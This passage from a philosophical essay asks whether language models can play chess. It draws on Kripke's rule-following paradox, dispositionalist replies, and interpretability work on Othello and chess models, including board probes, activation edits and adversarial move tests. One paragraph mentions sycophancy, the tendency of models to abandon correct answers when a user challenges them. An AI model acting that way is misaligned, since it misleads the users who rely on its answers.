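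Errors are a much more serious problem. Suppose that from move 60 the model nearly always takes the chance to win material by sending a bishop through a pawn, and also moves its king away from bishops that stand behind pawns. Its dispositions now fit the rules of quess almost exactly and fit those of chess badly. If the rules a model follows are the ones that best fit its dispositions, the model is playing quess without error. A harness would still reject the bishop moves, but that shows only which game the organisers are running. If the model instead left its king in line with bishops behind pawns, the sceptic would describe another game, in which bishops pass through pawns but do not give check through them.

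For any pattern of errors, one can devise a game whose rules permit it, so a purely dispositional account of rule-following leaves no room for systematic error. To the extent that Kimi K2's illegal moves in the Kaggle tournament followed a pattern, such an account implausibly implies that the model broke no rule of the game it was playing.

### Ideal conditions and self-correction

Dispositionalists usually reply that only some dispositions count, such as those a player would have in ideal conditions. Smith would carry if she were rested and attentive, and the model would move pawns legally if nothing interfered.

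Kripke thinks that any description of these conditions is either useless or circular. If we imagine a person with extra brain matter and an enormously long life, we have no idea how she would answer very long sums. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. If we instead imagine that she gets whatever she needs to carry out her intention to add, we assume that she intends to add, which is what the sceptic wants explained. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass in London is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there, and that a person might likewise be disposed to answer sums she could never reach. But the glass could break there without changing first, whereas a person would have to change to do the longest sums. Paul Boghossian points out that she might need a brain the size of the universe. He adds that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen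 with such a brain, but that this would not show that she has the potential to become world chess champion.

With language models we can change many of the conditions. We can shorten the game record, show the board as a diagram or allow more reasoning before each move. If the bishops then stop passing through pawns, we can reasonably infer that the long record caused the errors, but this assumes that they were errors. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, asks why some of a speaker's dispositions should fix what she means while others do not. For people, we have at least a rough idea of normal conditions, such as being sober and awake. A model behaves differently under thousands of prompts and several sampling settings, and none of these is obviously its normal condition. If we pick the settings because the model's moves in them are legal in chess, we have already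 assumed that it is following the rules of chess.

A more promising idea is that a player's mistakes are the moves she would take back. Jackman defends a version of this in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*. He thinks that all our dispositions together, rather than a privileged set of them, determine what we mean, and that a disposition is mistaken if it conflicts with more deeply entrenched ones. Someone who calls a distant raccoon a "cat" at dusk makes a mistake because she would call it a "raccoon" close up and believes that cats do not turn into raccoons when you shine a light on them.

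On this view we should ask what else the model is disposed to do. If it sends a bishop through a pawn at move 60 but answers that the pawn blocks the bishop when shown the same board without the move number, its dispositions conflict. If it also states that the rules never change during a game, quess fits it badly. Jackman adds that if a sceptic did find enough entrenched facts favouring quus, those facts would show that we had meant quus all along, and there would still be a fact about what we meant. Similarly, a model whose dispositions all favoured quess would be playing quess. I think most people could accept that verdict about a model that defended its bishop moves, objected when its opponents treated pawns as obstacles and explained the rule to beginners.

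However, taking moves back is weaker evidence in a language model than in a person. Models often give way when a user challenges a correct answer, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A model that withdraws g2d5 when the harness rejects it might therefore also withdraw a legal move. The Kaggle harness rejects only illegal moves, so its results don't show whether this would happen. A better test would also reject some legal moves and record whether the model keeps them after checking the board. Only a model that withdraws illegal moves much more readily than legal ones is using the rules of chess to correct itself.

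Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, raises a difficulty that even a selective model would face. Suppose someone calls some horses "cows" because she has a false idea of what cows look like. If her dispositions already make "cow" mean cow or horse, she was right, and learning what cows look like gives her no reason to change her mind. Accepting the correction is reasonable only if she meant cow all along. Jackman can reply that her readiness to accept it is itself one of the dispositions that determine what she meant. But he would then have to explain why it outweighs her habit of calling horses "cows", since the dispositions alone don't determine how much weight each should get.

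### Simpler rules and better dispositions

Quess looks contrived beside chess because it needs an extra clause. David Lewis thought this kind of difference solved Kripke's puzzle. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that a more natural function is a better candidate for what someone means. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction".

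Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both properties in physics and functions in mathematics. Others object that you know 125 is the right answer without first working out which hypothesis about your past is simplest. Chess raises a more basic difficulty, because its rules are not very natural either. Under the en passant rule, a pawn may capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. If a model never captures en passant and rejects the capture when its opponent tries it, a game without this rule is both simpler than chess and a better fit with the model's dispositions, so the model counts as making no mistake. Naturalness can decide between chess and quess when the record fits both, but it does not allow for systematic error.

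Jared Warren (2020) tries to show that dispositions can fix which rule a person follows, by specifying more carefully which dispositions count. You may be unable to finish a long sum, but you are disposed to perform each step, such as adding two digits and carrying one. These linked dispositions form what he calls a composite disposition to give the sum. To deal with mistakes, he counts only the answers that you are disposed to give in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and that you tend to repeat when you check. Situations are normal if nothing interferes with how your mind works.

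Warren's account handles occasional slips well. If a model requests g2d5 in three of a thousand runs from the same position and respects the pawn in all the others, Warren can call the three requests mistakes. But if it requests g2d5 in 990 runs, the request is general and stable, so whether it is a mistake depends on whether the situation is normal. Warren explains normality partly by the circumstances in which a creature's mental mechanisms developed. For a language model, the closest equivalent is training, which presumably contains fewer positions from move 60 than from move 6. If late positions are normal, the model plays quess; if they are not, we need to know what rules it follows in them. Berg thinks the only available answer is the rules it would follow in normal conditions, which takes us back to ideal conditions.

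Berg also shows that strange rules can meet the requirement of stability. To adapt his example, suppose we repeatedly ask a model whether g2d5 is legal at move 60, and it always says no. Its answers fit the rule that the move is illegal. They also come ever closer to fitting the rule that the move is illegal except when the question is asked for a prime-numbered time (the second, third, fifth and so on). The answers that break this second rule make up a quarter of the first 100, but only about 8 per cent of the first million. Their share keeps falling towards zero, which is all that stability requires.

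Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, objects that Warren's account, even before it addresses mistakes, takes for granted that we can tell when someone is using the same sign again. This problem also arises for language models, even though every token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. Nf3 and g1f3 can be the same move, and Nf3 can be a different move in another position, where the knight comes from d2. Whoever sorts the outputs into types therefore has to use the rules of chess.

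Warren's composite dispositions do suggest the experiment of giving a model the steps of a rule and seeing whether it performs them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, did this as part of an argument that Kripke's problem applies to language models. They gave ten open-weight models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it also wrote out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. With 35-digit numbers, its score on the sums fell to 39 per cent, and that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero.

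Barman and colleagues take such declines to show that the models have not fully learned to apply a rule to its own output. The drop for Qwen3-32B does not look like good evidence of this. If the model had the same small chance of a slip at every digit, a 90 per cent success rate on five-digit numbers would fall to 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, on 35-digit numbers, not far above its actual rate. A careful person adding in her head would also do worse on 35-digit numbers than on five-digit ones. Llama's collapse is harder to explain this way, because the same calculation gives an expected success rate of 25 per cent.

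The 24 correct workings show that a correct sum is poor evidence that a model used the rule it was given, and finding this out requires only more behavioural evidence. But no result would satisfy Kripke's sceptic. Even if a model added 35-digit numbers perfectly, with every step in order, its answers would still fit a rule that gives 5 for longer numbers.

### Agreement with other players

The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf is to stop looking for a fact about the individual. We are entitled to say that Jones means plus by "+" if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and his mistakes are not too bizarre, as answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be.

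Chess seems to suit this solution well, since its rules are public and arbiters enforce them. If a model enters a chess tournament, g2d5 is a mistake at move 60 because the other players, the organisers and the harness all treat it as one, whatever the model is disposed to do. This is the only reply that deals easily with systematic error, because it takes the standard of correctness from outside the player, which a pure dispositionalist cannot do.

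It is less clear whether a model takes part in the practice or is only judged by it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce outputs that match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. But people evaluate and correct language models in post-training and in use. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), the philosopher Reto Gubelmann thinks that training on human feedback is enough to bring models into some practices with norms. The paper rejects this, arguing that a participant must also be able to give and ask for reasons, make commitments and be held responsible for them.

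Models produce text in which they give and ask for reasons, so the dispute is about commitment and responsibility. A model that forfeits a game suffers a penalty, but it is not obvious that anyone holds it responsible in the way a club holds a member responsible for cheating. Perhaps a model does not have to be a full member of a community for its words to have meaning. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words may refer to things because of the model's place in the community that produced its training data. If that is right, "bishop" in a model's output could mean the chess piece even if nobody holds the model responsible for how it moves one.

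Barman and colleagues point out that a shared practice may fix which moves are correct, but does not establish what capacity produces them. Some of the doubts about the individual also apply to the community. All chess players together have reached only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and a whole community can be disposed to make the same mistake, such as taking horses for cows on dark nights. Kripke could accept this, because on his account agreement entitles us to say that someone follows a rule, but following the rule does not consist in that agreement.

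### Whether one can describe the ability from outside

Michael Dummett also thought that meaning depends on a shared practice, and he concluded from this that knowing a first language involves an ability to use its words. *Conocimiento práctico y conocimiento del lenguaje* (Dummett 1978), a version of a lecture better known in English as *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?*, argues that we cannot explain someone's grasp of her first language by saying that she attaches concepts to words. We can explain her grasp of a second language by saying that she translates it into her first, since a person or a well-programmed computer could in principle translate between two languages without understanding either. But there is no language behind the first one, so to say that she attaches the right concept to a word, we have to say that she is able to use the word in a certain way.

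This ability has to show itself in use. If understanding were a hidden process in each speaker, we could only hypothesise that two people meant the same by their words, and perhaps nobody could establish that they did. Dummett concludes that we should describe the practice of speaking a language without presupposing an understanding of what it is to have the thoughts that the language expresses.

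McGinn, in *Is Language a Practical Capacity?*, objects that much speech has no practical purpose, since people recite poems and discuss quantum physics. This is true, but "practical" has more than one sense. Knowing how to play chess is a practical ability in the sense that matters here, even though chess has no practical purpose either.

Dummett himself saw that speaking a language differs from a skill such as swimming. Someone who cannot swim can still know what swimming is and see whether others are doing it, but someone who knows no Spanish does not know in the same way what speaking Spanish is, and could not tell a Spanish speaker from someone making similar noises. So learning Spanish partly involves learning what counts as speaking it. Chess seems closer to Spanish than to swimming. Someone who knows none of the rules can see two people moving pieces but cannot tell whether they are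 playing chess, playing quess or making it up as they go along.

If an ability includes a grasp of what counts as doing the thing, it is hard to describe the ability without mentioning that grasp. John McDowell pressed this objection against Dummett in *In Defence of Modesty* (1987). He argued that if we describe what speakers do without mentioning that their words have meaning, our description will not show them to be expressing thoughts at all. On his view, we should describe the ability in terms that include meaning, for example by saying that a speaker can tell people in Spanish that it is raining, and we should not expect to build this description up from facts about noises and circumstances.

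The chess example supports McDowell. A list of positions and printed characters will always fit more than one game. If we say that the model keeps its bishop on g2 because the pawn blocks it, we exclude quess, but we also credit the model with some grasp of the rule. Using chess concepts to classify a model's outputs, but not to describe the model, is still a sensible compromise for collecting evidence without begging the question. But if McDowell is right, describing the evidence only in this way will never amount to saying that the model has the ability.

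McDowell does not conclude that there is no such ability, because he thinks Kripke's paradox rests on a false assumption, namely that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can fit some actions and not others. Without that assumption, we do not need the further fact that the sceptic demands. This may be right about people, whom everyone already describes in terms of meaning. It helps less with language models, because people disagree about whether to describe them in those terms, and McDowell's view gives no way to decide.

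### People have the same problem

If a model is not really playing chess because nothing in its behaviour makes it a player of chess rather than quess, then nobody plays chess. Nothing in Magnus Carlsen's behaviour makes him a player of chess rather than quess either, if we choose a late enough move for the rules to change. Anyone who wants the argument to count against models alone needs a further premise about something that people have and models lack, such as membership of a community or a sense that one's own moves are appropriate. The case against models then rests on that premise, which one can assess without mentioning quus.

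The argument also does not show that games are poor evidence. Kripke's sceptic grants every fact about the player and asks what meaning consists in. Someone who cannot answer may still be quite sure that a colleague means plus by "+". Similarly, a long run of legal moves in unfamiliar positions can be excellent evidence that a model plays chess, even if nobody can say what following the rules of chess consists in.

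The argument damages the theory that following certain rules is just being disposed to behave in a way that fits them. How much this matters for practical abilities depends on whether they require following rules in so strict a sense. We can test whether a model reliably keeps to the chess federation's rules and plays well without knowing which rules it is following. A model that regularly moves bishops through pawns from move 60 onward has a limited ability to play chess, even if its ability to play quess, where those moves are legal, has no such limit.

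Small differences in the rules that players have in mind may not matter much either. Many people play for years with a false belief about en passant or castling and find out only when an opponent objects, but we still say that they were playing chess all along.

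## The view that the inner process decides

Some philosophers think that an ability depends partly on the process behind the behaviour. For example, two people playing a board game might make the same moves, but one works out each move from what is on the board, while the other finds the game so far in an enormous book and copies the move printed beside it. These philosophers think that the second person cannot really play, even though the moves are the same.

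### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known argument for this view uses a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers take every conversation that two people could type in an hour and list those in which one person always replies sensibly. The list is finite because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and prints the next sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three sentences, and so on. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a version in which the listed replies imitate the way Block's aunt Bertha talks.

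The machine could keep up any conversation for an hour, but Block thinks it would be about as intelligent as a toaster. If he is right, intelligence cannot simply be a disposition to reply sensibly. Sensible conversation may still be good evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the machine, so anything that actually talks sensibly for an hour must work in some other way.

The example is less convincing for chess. Programmers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, and an engine that consults the stored results plays these endings perfectly. Most people would say that such an engine can win from a winning position, whether or not it understands anything. So one can accept Block's conclusion about intelligence and still hold that an engine with a big enough table of stored results would be able to play chess.

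Language models are not literally tables of this kind, because they have far too little memory. If an opponent has about thirty legal moves on each turn, she can play her first ten moves in roughly 590 trillion ways. The chess model in Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, has 50 million weights, so a table covering those ten moves would have to fit about twelve million sequences into each weight. In a random sample of 100 of the model's games, every game differed from all those in its training data by the tenth turn.

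Models also handle inputs that nobody could have stored for them. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the board game Othello, and at its best 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When they removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal in tests on games of every kind. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models without showing them any examples. The rules often went against familiar word patterns, but some of the models' translations matched the answer key exactly.

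A defender of the table view can reply that models look up approximate matches. Suppose a translation program groups English words by the pairs of letters in them. It has no entry for "kitty", but it puts the word in the same group as "kitten" and prints *chaton*. Yetman answers that the groups are stored representations of features of the input, so approximate lookup is one way of processing representations rather than an alternative to it. He accepts that models sometimes just retrieve memorised text.

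### Tacit knowledge

If a model is not a table, we still need to know what sort of inner process would make it a chess player. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes an answer from the philosopher Martin Davies, who distinguished three ways a system can relate to a rule. A chess engine has explicit knowledge of the rules, because programmers wrote them into its code and it consults them. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, as a model's games may fit the rules of both chess and quess. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody wrote the rule into it, but the rule describes an internal structure that guides its behaviour.

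Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge.

1. **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do, and so do records of chess games.
2. **Causal systematicity.** When many pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single component is a common cause of them all. For example, one component is at work whenever a question about the Eiffel Tower leads to the answer "Paris".
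3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with related meanings share some physical property, and this property makes the system process them with the same component.

The second condition matters most because it distinguishes systems that behave identically as long as nobody interferes with them. A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately might give the same answers as a network with a common component. But changing one part of the first network would change only one answer, while changing the common component in the second would change them all.

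Examining the network's components helps with quess, the game in which bishops may pass through pawns from move 60. If one component makes the network treat pawns as blocking bishops at every stage, disabling it should make the network let bishops through pawns at both move 6 and move 80. If a different component takes over at move 60, the network is built for quess. Kripke's sceptic could still question what the component's job is, but he could question any mechanism in a person's head in the same way.

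Davies himself thought neural networks fail the third condition. The word "coffee" produces different activity in a network in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no single property. Budding replies that the inputs need not share an identical property. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs down the same path.

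Her evidence for the second condition comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They located the part of the network that seemed to store a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, and changed its weights so that the model answered "Rome" instead of "Paris". The model then usually gave the new answer to rephrased questions too, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rephrased questions, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the network stores a fact.

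In chess, the main related inputs are move sequences that reach the same position, such as 1 Nf3 Nf6 2 c4 and 1 c4 Nf6 2 Nf3. A model that treats both sequences alike needs an internal state that both produce, and the obvious candidate is a record of where the pieces are.

### Reading a board from a network

Li and colleagues looked for such a record in their Othello model, Othello-GPT. Othello is a good test because the board changes so much. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips the trapped discs to her colour, and one disc may change colour many times. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network has eight layers and 25 million weights, and it learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, never a board or the rules.

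As a network processes a game record, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train, after they have finished training the network, to work out from these numbers what is on each square. Karvonen's chess probes calculate

P = softmax(A · W),

where A is a list of 512 activations and W is a table of 512 × 13 weights. This gives 13 scores for each square, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece and one for an empty square, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Probes like this are called linear, because apart from that last step they only multiply and add.

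Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read the Othello board accurately. This left open the possibility, as van Duijn and colleagues note, that the probe, rather than the network, was computing the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe works very well when it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. This makes sense because the same network predicts moves for both sides, and the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

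Karvonen extended the method to chess in 2024. He trained a model to predict the records of 16 million games between people, one character at a time. Its moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and it won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which he estimated at about 1300 Elo. His best probe identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares. A probe on an untrained network reached 74.7 per cent, so only the accuracy above that level is evidence of what the model learned.

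Comparing a probe with the right baseline can change what we conclude from it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes on Othello-GPT with the simple method of assigning each disc to the player who placed it, ignoring every later change of colour. The linear probe for black and white classified 74.5 per cent of squares correctly, fewer than the simple method. The linear probe for the current player's and the opponent's discs classified 98.6 per cent correctly, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the simple method and a perfect score. Only the second result shows that the network keeps track of which discs have changed colour.

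### Why changing the board is better evidence

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations. A doctor may be able to tell from an accountant's calloused fingertips that he plays the guitar, but the calluses don't affect his accounting. Likewise, a network's activations might contain information about the board that doesn't affect its moves. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that showing such an effect requires changing only the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

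*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a comparison. Suppose you are playing Othello and hear a caller name moves that are nearly always legal. You then find a grid made of two kinds of seeds that matches your board exactly. You would naturally conclude that the caller is using the grid, and you could check by swapping one seed and listening to whether the next call fits the altered grid.

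Nanda and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT by adding numbers to its activations that changed its representation of one disc from the opponent's to the current player's. The moves it predicted were then legal on the altered board. Karvonen did a similar test with a chess model in 5,000 positions. In each, he chose a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the activations, but left the written record of the game unchanged. He then counted how many of the model's moves would be legal on a board without that piece. Without the deletion, 40.5 per cent were legal, mainly because the model kept moving the missing piece. The deletion raised this to 92 per cent.

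These results are hard to explain unless the model uses something like a board to choose its moves. But the edits are not very precise. After Karvonen deleted a pawn, the probe also became less certain about the other pawns. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that several layers may build and use the board together, so researchers can read it from one layer but may need to change several to control what the model does.

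Another of Karvonen's experiments suggests that looking inside a model can reveal an ability that does not show in its play. When games began with 20 random moves, his larger model won only 16.7 per cent of them against Stockfish. He had found a pattern of activations that distinguished strong players' games from weak players' games, and when he added the pattern for strong play, the model won 43.2 per cent. He suggests that the random moves made the games look like games between weak players, so the model predicted weak moves. If so, its poor results came partly from being trained to predict the next move rather than to find the best one.

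Representing the board is still different from knowing the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves, and both steps involve the rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on games from more than one version of Othello's rules. A probe trained on one version could edit the network's board for another version nearly as well as that version's own probe. So a network can represent the board in much the same way while playing two different games, and we could not tell from a chess model's inner board whether it was playing chess or quess.

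*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the probes and edits that Othello-GPT has a "systematic understanding" of Othello. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report the same kind of evidence for more ordinary models. They trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. But a probe can be right about nearly every square while the network does badly as soon as a game becomes unusual.

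### Maps that do not fit together

Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed this with the streets of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for millions of journeys between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Nearly 100 per cent of the models' predicted turns were possible, and a probe correctly identified the intersection a journey had reached in more than 90 per cent of cases.

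Proponents of this view argue that a high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence of ability. In a version of Connect Four with a thousand rows, players would drop discs into seven columns until the board was full. A program that picked columns at random and kept no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns would rarely be full.

Their own test looks further ahead. Let q(s) be the position that a sequence of moves s leads to, and L(s) the set of continuations that the model accepts after s. If the model has a coherent map, then

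q(s₁) = q(s₂) implies L(s₁) = L(s₂).

Two routes to the same corner should leave the same onward routes open. The model trained on shortest routes passed this test for only 10 per cent of the pairs of routes. A model trained on random walks passed for half of the pairs, although the probe identified its location correctly 99 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the second model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. They also took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the model's. The map they drew from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random mistakes in following an accurate map.

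The incoherence mattered when the models had to take detours. The model trained on shortest routes normally completed 99 per cent of its journeys with valid turns. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, it completed 66 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it completed only 6 per cent. The model trained on random walks still completed every journey with 10 per cent of its turns replaced. The Othello models differed in a similar way. The model trained on random games, in which Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues had found a representation of the board, passed the tests and coped with detours, while one trained on championship games failed at both.

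Vafa and colleagues' tests use only the models' outputs, but they exposed a defect that the probe had missed. This counts against the view that inner evidence always reveals more than behaviour does.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess models more aggressively by training 24 of them and writing a program to play White against each. At each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. On ordinary games, the models with the most training data produced legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time. Yet the program forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of its games against one of these models, trained on ten million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games did much better when play began from familiar openings. When play began after 60 random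 moves, however, the program forced an illegal move in 86 per cent of games, 48 percentage points more than from familiar openings.

Some of the models behaved a little like players of quess. The longest games in the training data had 150 moves, and many models trained on a lot of data suddenly became very unreliable once a game passed that length. One would expect this if part of what they had learned was tied to the move number rather than to the board.

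Balogh and Jelasity also used probes to test whether the illegal moves came from mistakes about the board, and found that most did not. When they used their program to try to confuse the probe on the model trained on human games, only 19 per cent of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. The rest were illegal on the decoded board too. Kimi K2 similarly wrote down the right position and then chose a move that the piece could not make.

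They conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of their models, which seems to conflict with Karvonen's edits. This may be partly because their probes read the last layer, whereas Karvonen's were most accurate in the twelfth of sixteen. A board that helped to select a move in an earlier layer could leave a trace in the last layer that no longer affects anything. Their result is therefore evidence against a causal role for boards decoded from the last layer, but it does not show that these models never use a board.

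### Whether behaviour alone is ever evidence

Some researchers think that people are too quick to see minds everywhere, so we should not count behaviour as evidence of a cognitive capacity until we have found the right inner features. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in the work of several critics of language models. For Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, the required feature is a connection between words and the world. For Gary Marcus, it is a certain kind of symbolic representation.

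Rushing states the rule in terms of probabilities. To apply it to chess, let H be the hypothesis that a model can play, E the evidence that it has passed a test such as playing forty games without an illegal move, and A the claim that it has an inner board. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, and ¬ means "not". The central claim is that H is independent of E:

P(H | E) = P(H).

Once we take A into account, however, behaviour does matter:

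P(H | E, A) > P(H | A);

P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A);

P(H | E, A) > P(H | E).

So passing counts in favour of a model that has an inner board, failing counts against a model that lacks one, and a model that passes is more likely to be able to play if it has an inner board. Each claim sounds reasonable, but Rushing proves that together they imply

P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E).

In other words, a model that fails the test is more likely to have an inner board than one that passes. Eighty imaginary models show how this happens:

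| | With an inner board | Without an inner board | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass the test** | 8 of 10 can play | 12 of 30 can play | 20 of 40 can play |
| **Fail the test** | 18 of 30 can play | 2 of 10 can play | 20 of 40 can play |

Half of the models that pass the test can play, and so can half of those that fail, so the result is no evidence of whether a model can play. Among models with an inner board, 80 per cent of those that pass can play, compared with 60 per cent of those that fail. Among models without one, the figures are 40 and 20 per cent. These advantages can cancel out overall only if inner boards are more common among the models that fail, and here 75 per cent of those models have one, compared with 25 per cent of those that pass.

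This is absurd, as Rushing says, because anyone who thinks inner boards matter thinks they help produce good play. By the same reasoning, failing to answer our questions would make a rubbish bin more likely to grasp meaning. The result also holds if we assume that no model without an inner board can play. The chance that a passing model can play is then the chance that it has an inner board, multiplied by the chance that a passing model with one can play. Among models with an inner board, those that pass are more likely to be able to play than those that fail. So if passing and failing models are equally likely to be able to play, passing models must be less likely to have an inner board.

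Rushing also considers a more cautious rule, which treats behaviour alone as very weak evidence. He argues that this rule usually has the same absurd result, unless we think that almost everything would pass the test. This second argument seems less successful. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models pass. Inner boards are found in 30 of the models that pass, 24 of which can play, and in 20 of the models that fail, 8 of which can play. The only other model that can play passes but has no board. Learning that a model has passed then raises the chance that it can play only from 3.3 to 5 per cent, yet inner boards are still more common among the models that pass, as they should be. The cautious rule is therefore coherent for someone who thinks that inner boards are rare, but the results with probes and edits suggest that they are common in models trained on large numbers of games.

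Rushing recommends that we drop both rules and instead use our best theories to estimate how likely a system without the ability would be to behave as this one does, changing the theories when a system surprises us. On this approach, evidence about the inner process changes how much we should infer from forty clean games, but the games are some evidence of the ability even before anyone has looked inside the system.

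### Doubts about looking inside

Evidence about inner structure depends on behaviour. Researchers train a probe on labels that give the actual piece on each square, and they judge an edit by whether the model's next moves fit the altered board. Budding accepts that finding tacit knowledge in a network takes a good deal of interpretation. The inner evidence still adds something, because an edit creates circumstances that no prompt could. But someone who thinks behaviour can never support a claim about ability cannot consistently trust the edits.

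Cappelen and Dever, who infer from ChatGPT's answers that it has beliefs and goals, go further and claim that interpretability research cannot reveal mental states at all. This claim has some merit, since someone who studied every cell in Smith's brain but knew nothing of what Smith says and does would have no idea which pattern of activity was his belief that Paris is in France. However, we may learn about a practical ability from an experiment that doesn't reveal a mental state. Karvonen's edits show that his model's moves depend on something that represents the positions of the pieces, which is relevant to whether the model can play chess even if it has no beliefs.

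Another worry is that people who insist on the right inner process are demanding that machines work as we do. The cognitive scientist Ellie Pavlick, whom Rushing quotes, admits that looking inside models holds them to a higher standard than people, and says that this is "the entire point". But she is asking whether language models can serve as models of the human mind, which requires a similar mechanism. Whether something can play chess is a different question. Nobody denies that Stockfish can, although it examines millions of positions a second, which no human could do.

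The inner process may also matter because knowing it lets us predict where else someone would succeed. In an example of Yetman's, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she gets there by a route she has never taken. She may have consulted a map, tried every street in turn, or followed a habit of always turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in her town. We cannot tell which from her arrival alone. If it was the habit, she would get lost in another town, or in her own if someone closed a street. When we ask whether she can find her way around, we seem mostly to want to know where else she would succeed. If some unfamiliar method would get her to the school from any starting point, in any town and whichever streets were closed, it is hard to see why she would need a map as well.

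## The view that an ability is reliable success when the model tries

If Maha knows her way around town, we expect her to get to the school whenever she tries. According to the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, someone can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Some versions have "chose" or "intended" in place of "tried". The analysis explains how a chess player keeps her ability while reading a novel. On this view, what goes on inside her when she plays makes no difference to whether she has the ability.

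### The missed putt and the red sweets

J. L. Austin gave the most famous counterexample in his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956). A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. Since he tried and missed, the conditional analysis implies that he could not have holed it. Austin says the golfer means he could have holed it in the conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it if they had been slightly different. Austin thought that human abilities are by nature liable to fail now and then, perhaps for no reason.

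An obvious fix is to require that the golfer would usually succeed if he tried. This leaves open whether he could have holed that particular putt, which is what interested Austin. But people who ask whether a model can play chess are mostly asking about a general ability, and for that the fix seems good enough.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is the reverse, that the conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability. A man has a bowl of small red sweets in front of him. They remind him of drops of blood, and this horrifies him so much that he cannot choose to take one. The conditional is true of him, because he would succeed if he chose to take a sweet, yet he is unable to take one. Adding "usually" to the conditional does not help, because he would succeed every time he chose to.

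Some people can also do a thing, but not by trying to do it. A woman might dance well until she thinks about dancing, then get nervous and flail. Mandelkern and colleagues proposed an amendment in 2017 that deals with both her and Lehrer's man. On their account, someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to her and, if she tried to do *that*, she would typically do the thing. The dancer might succeed by trying to follow her partner, but Lehrer's man has no available action that would end with a sweet in his hand.

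### Three requirements

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They ask what an evaluator should mean by saying that a model can do something. They do not claim that this analysis is the right account of human abilities, or that models are agents.

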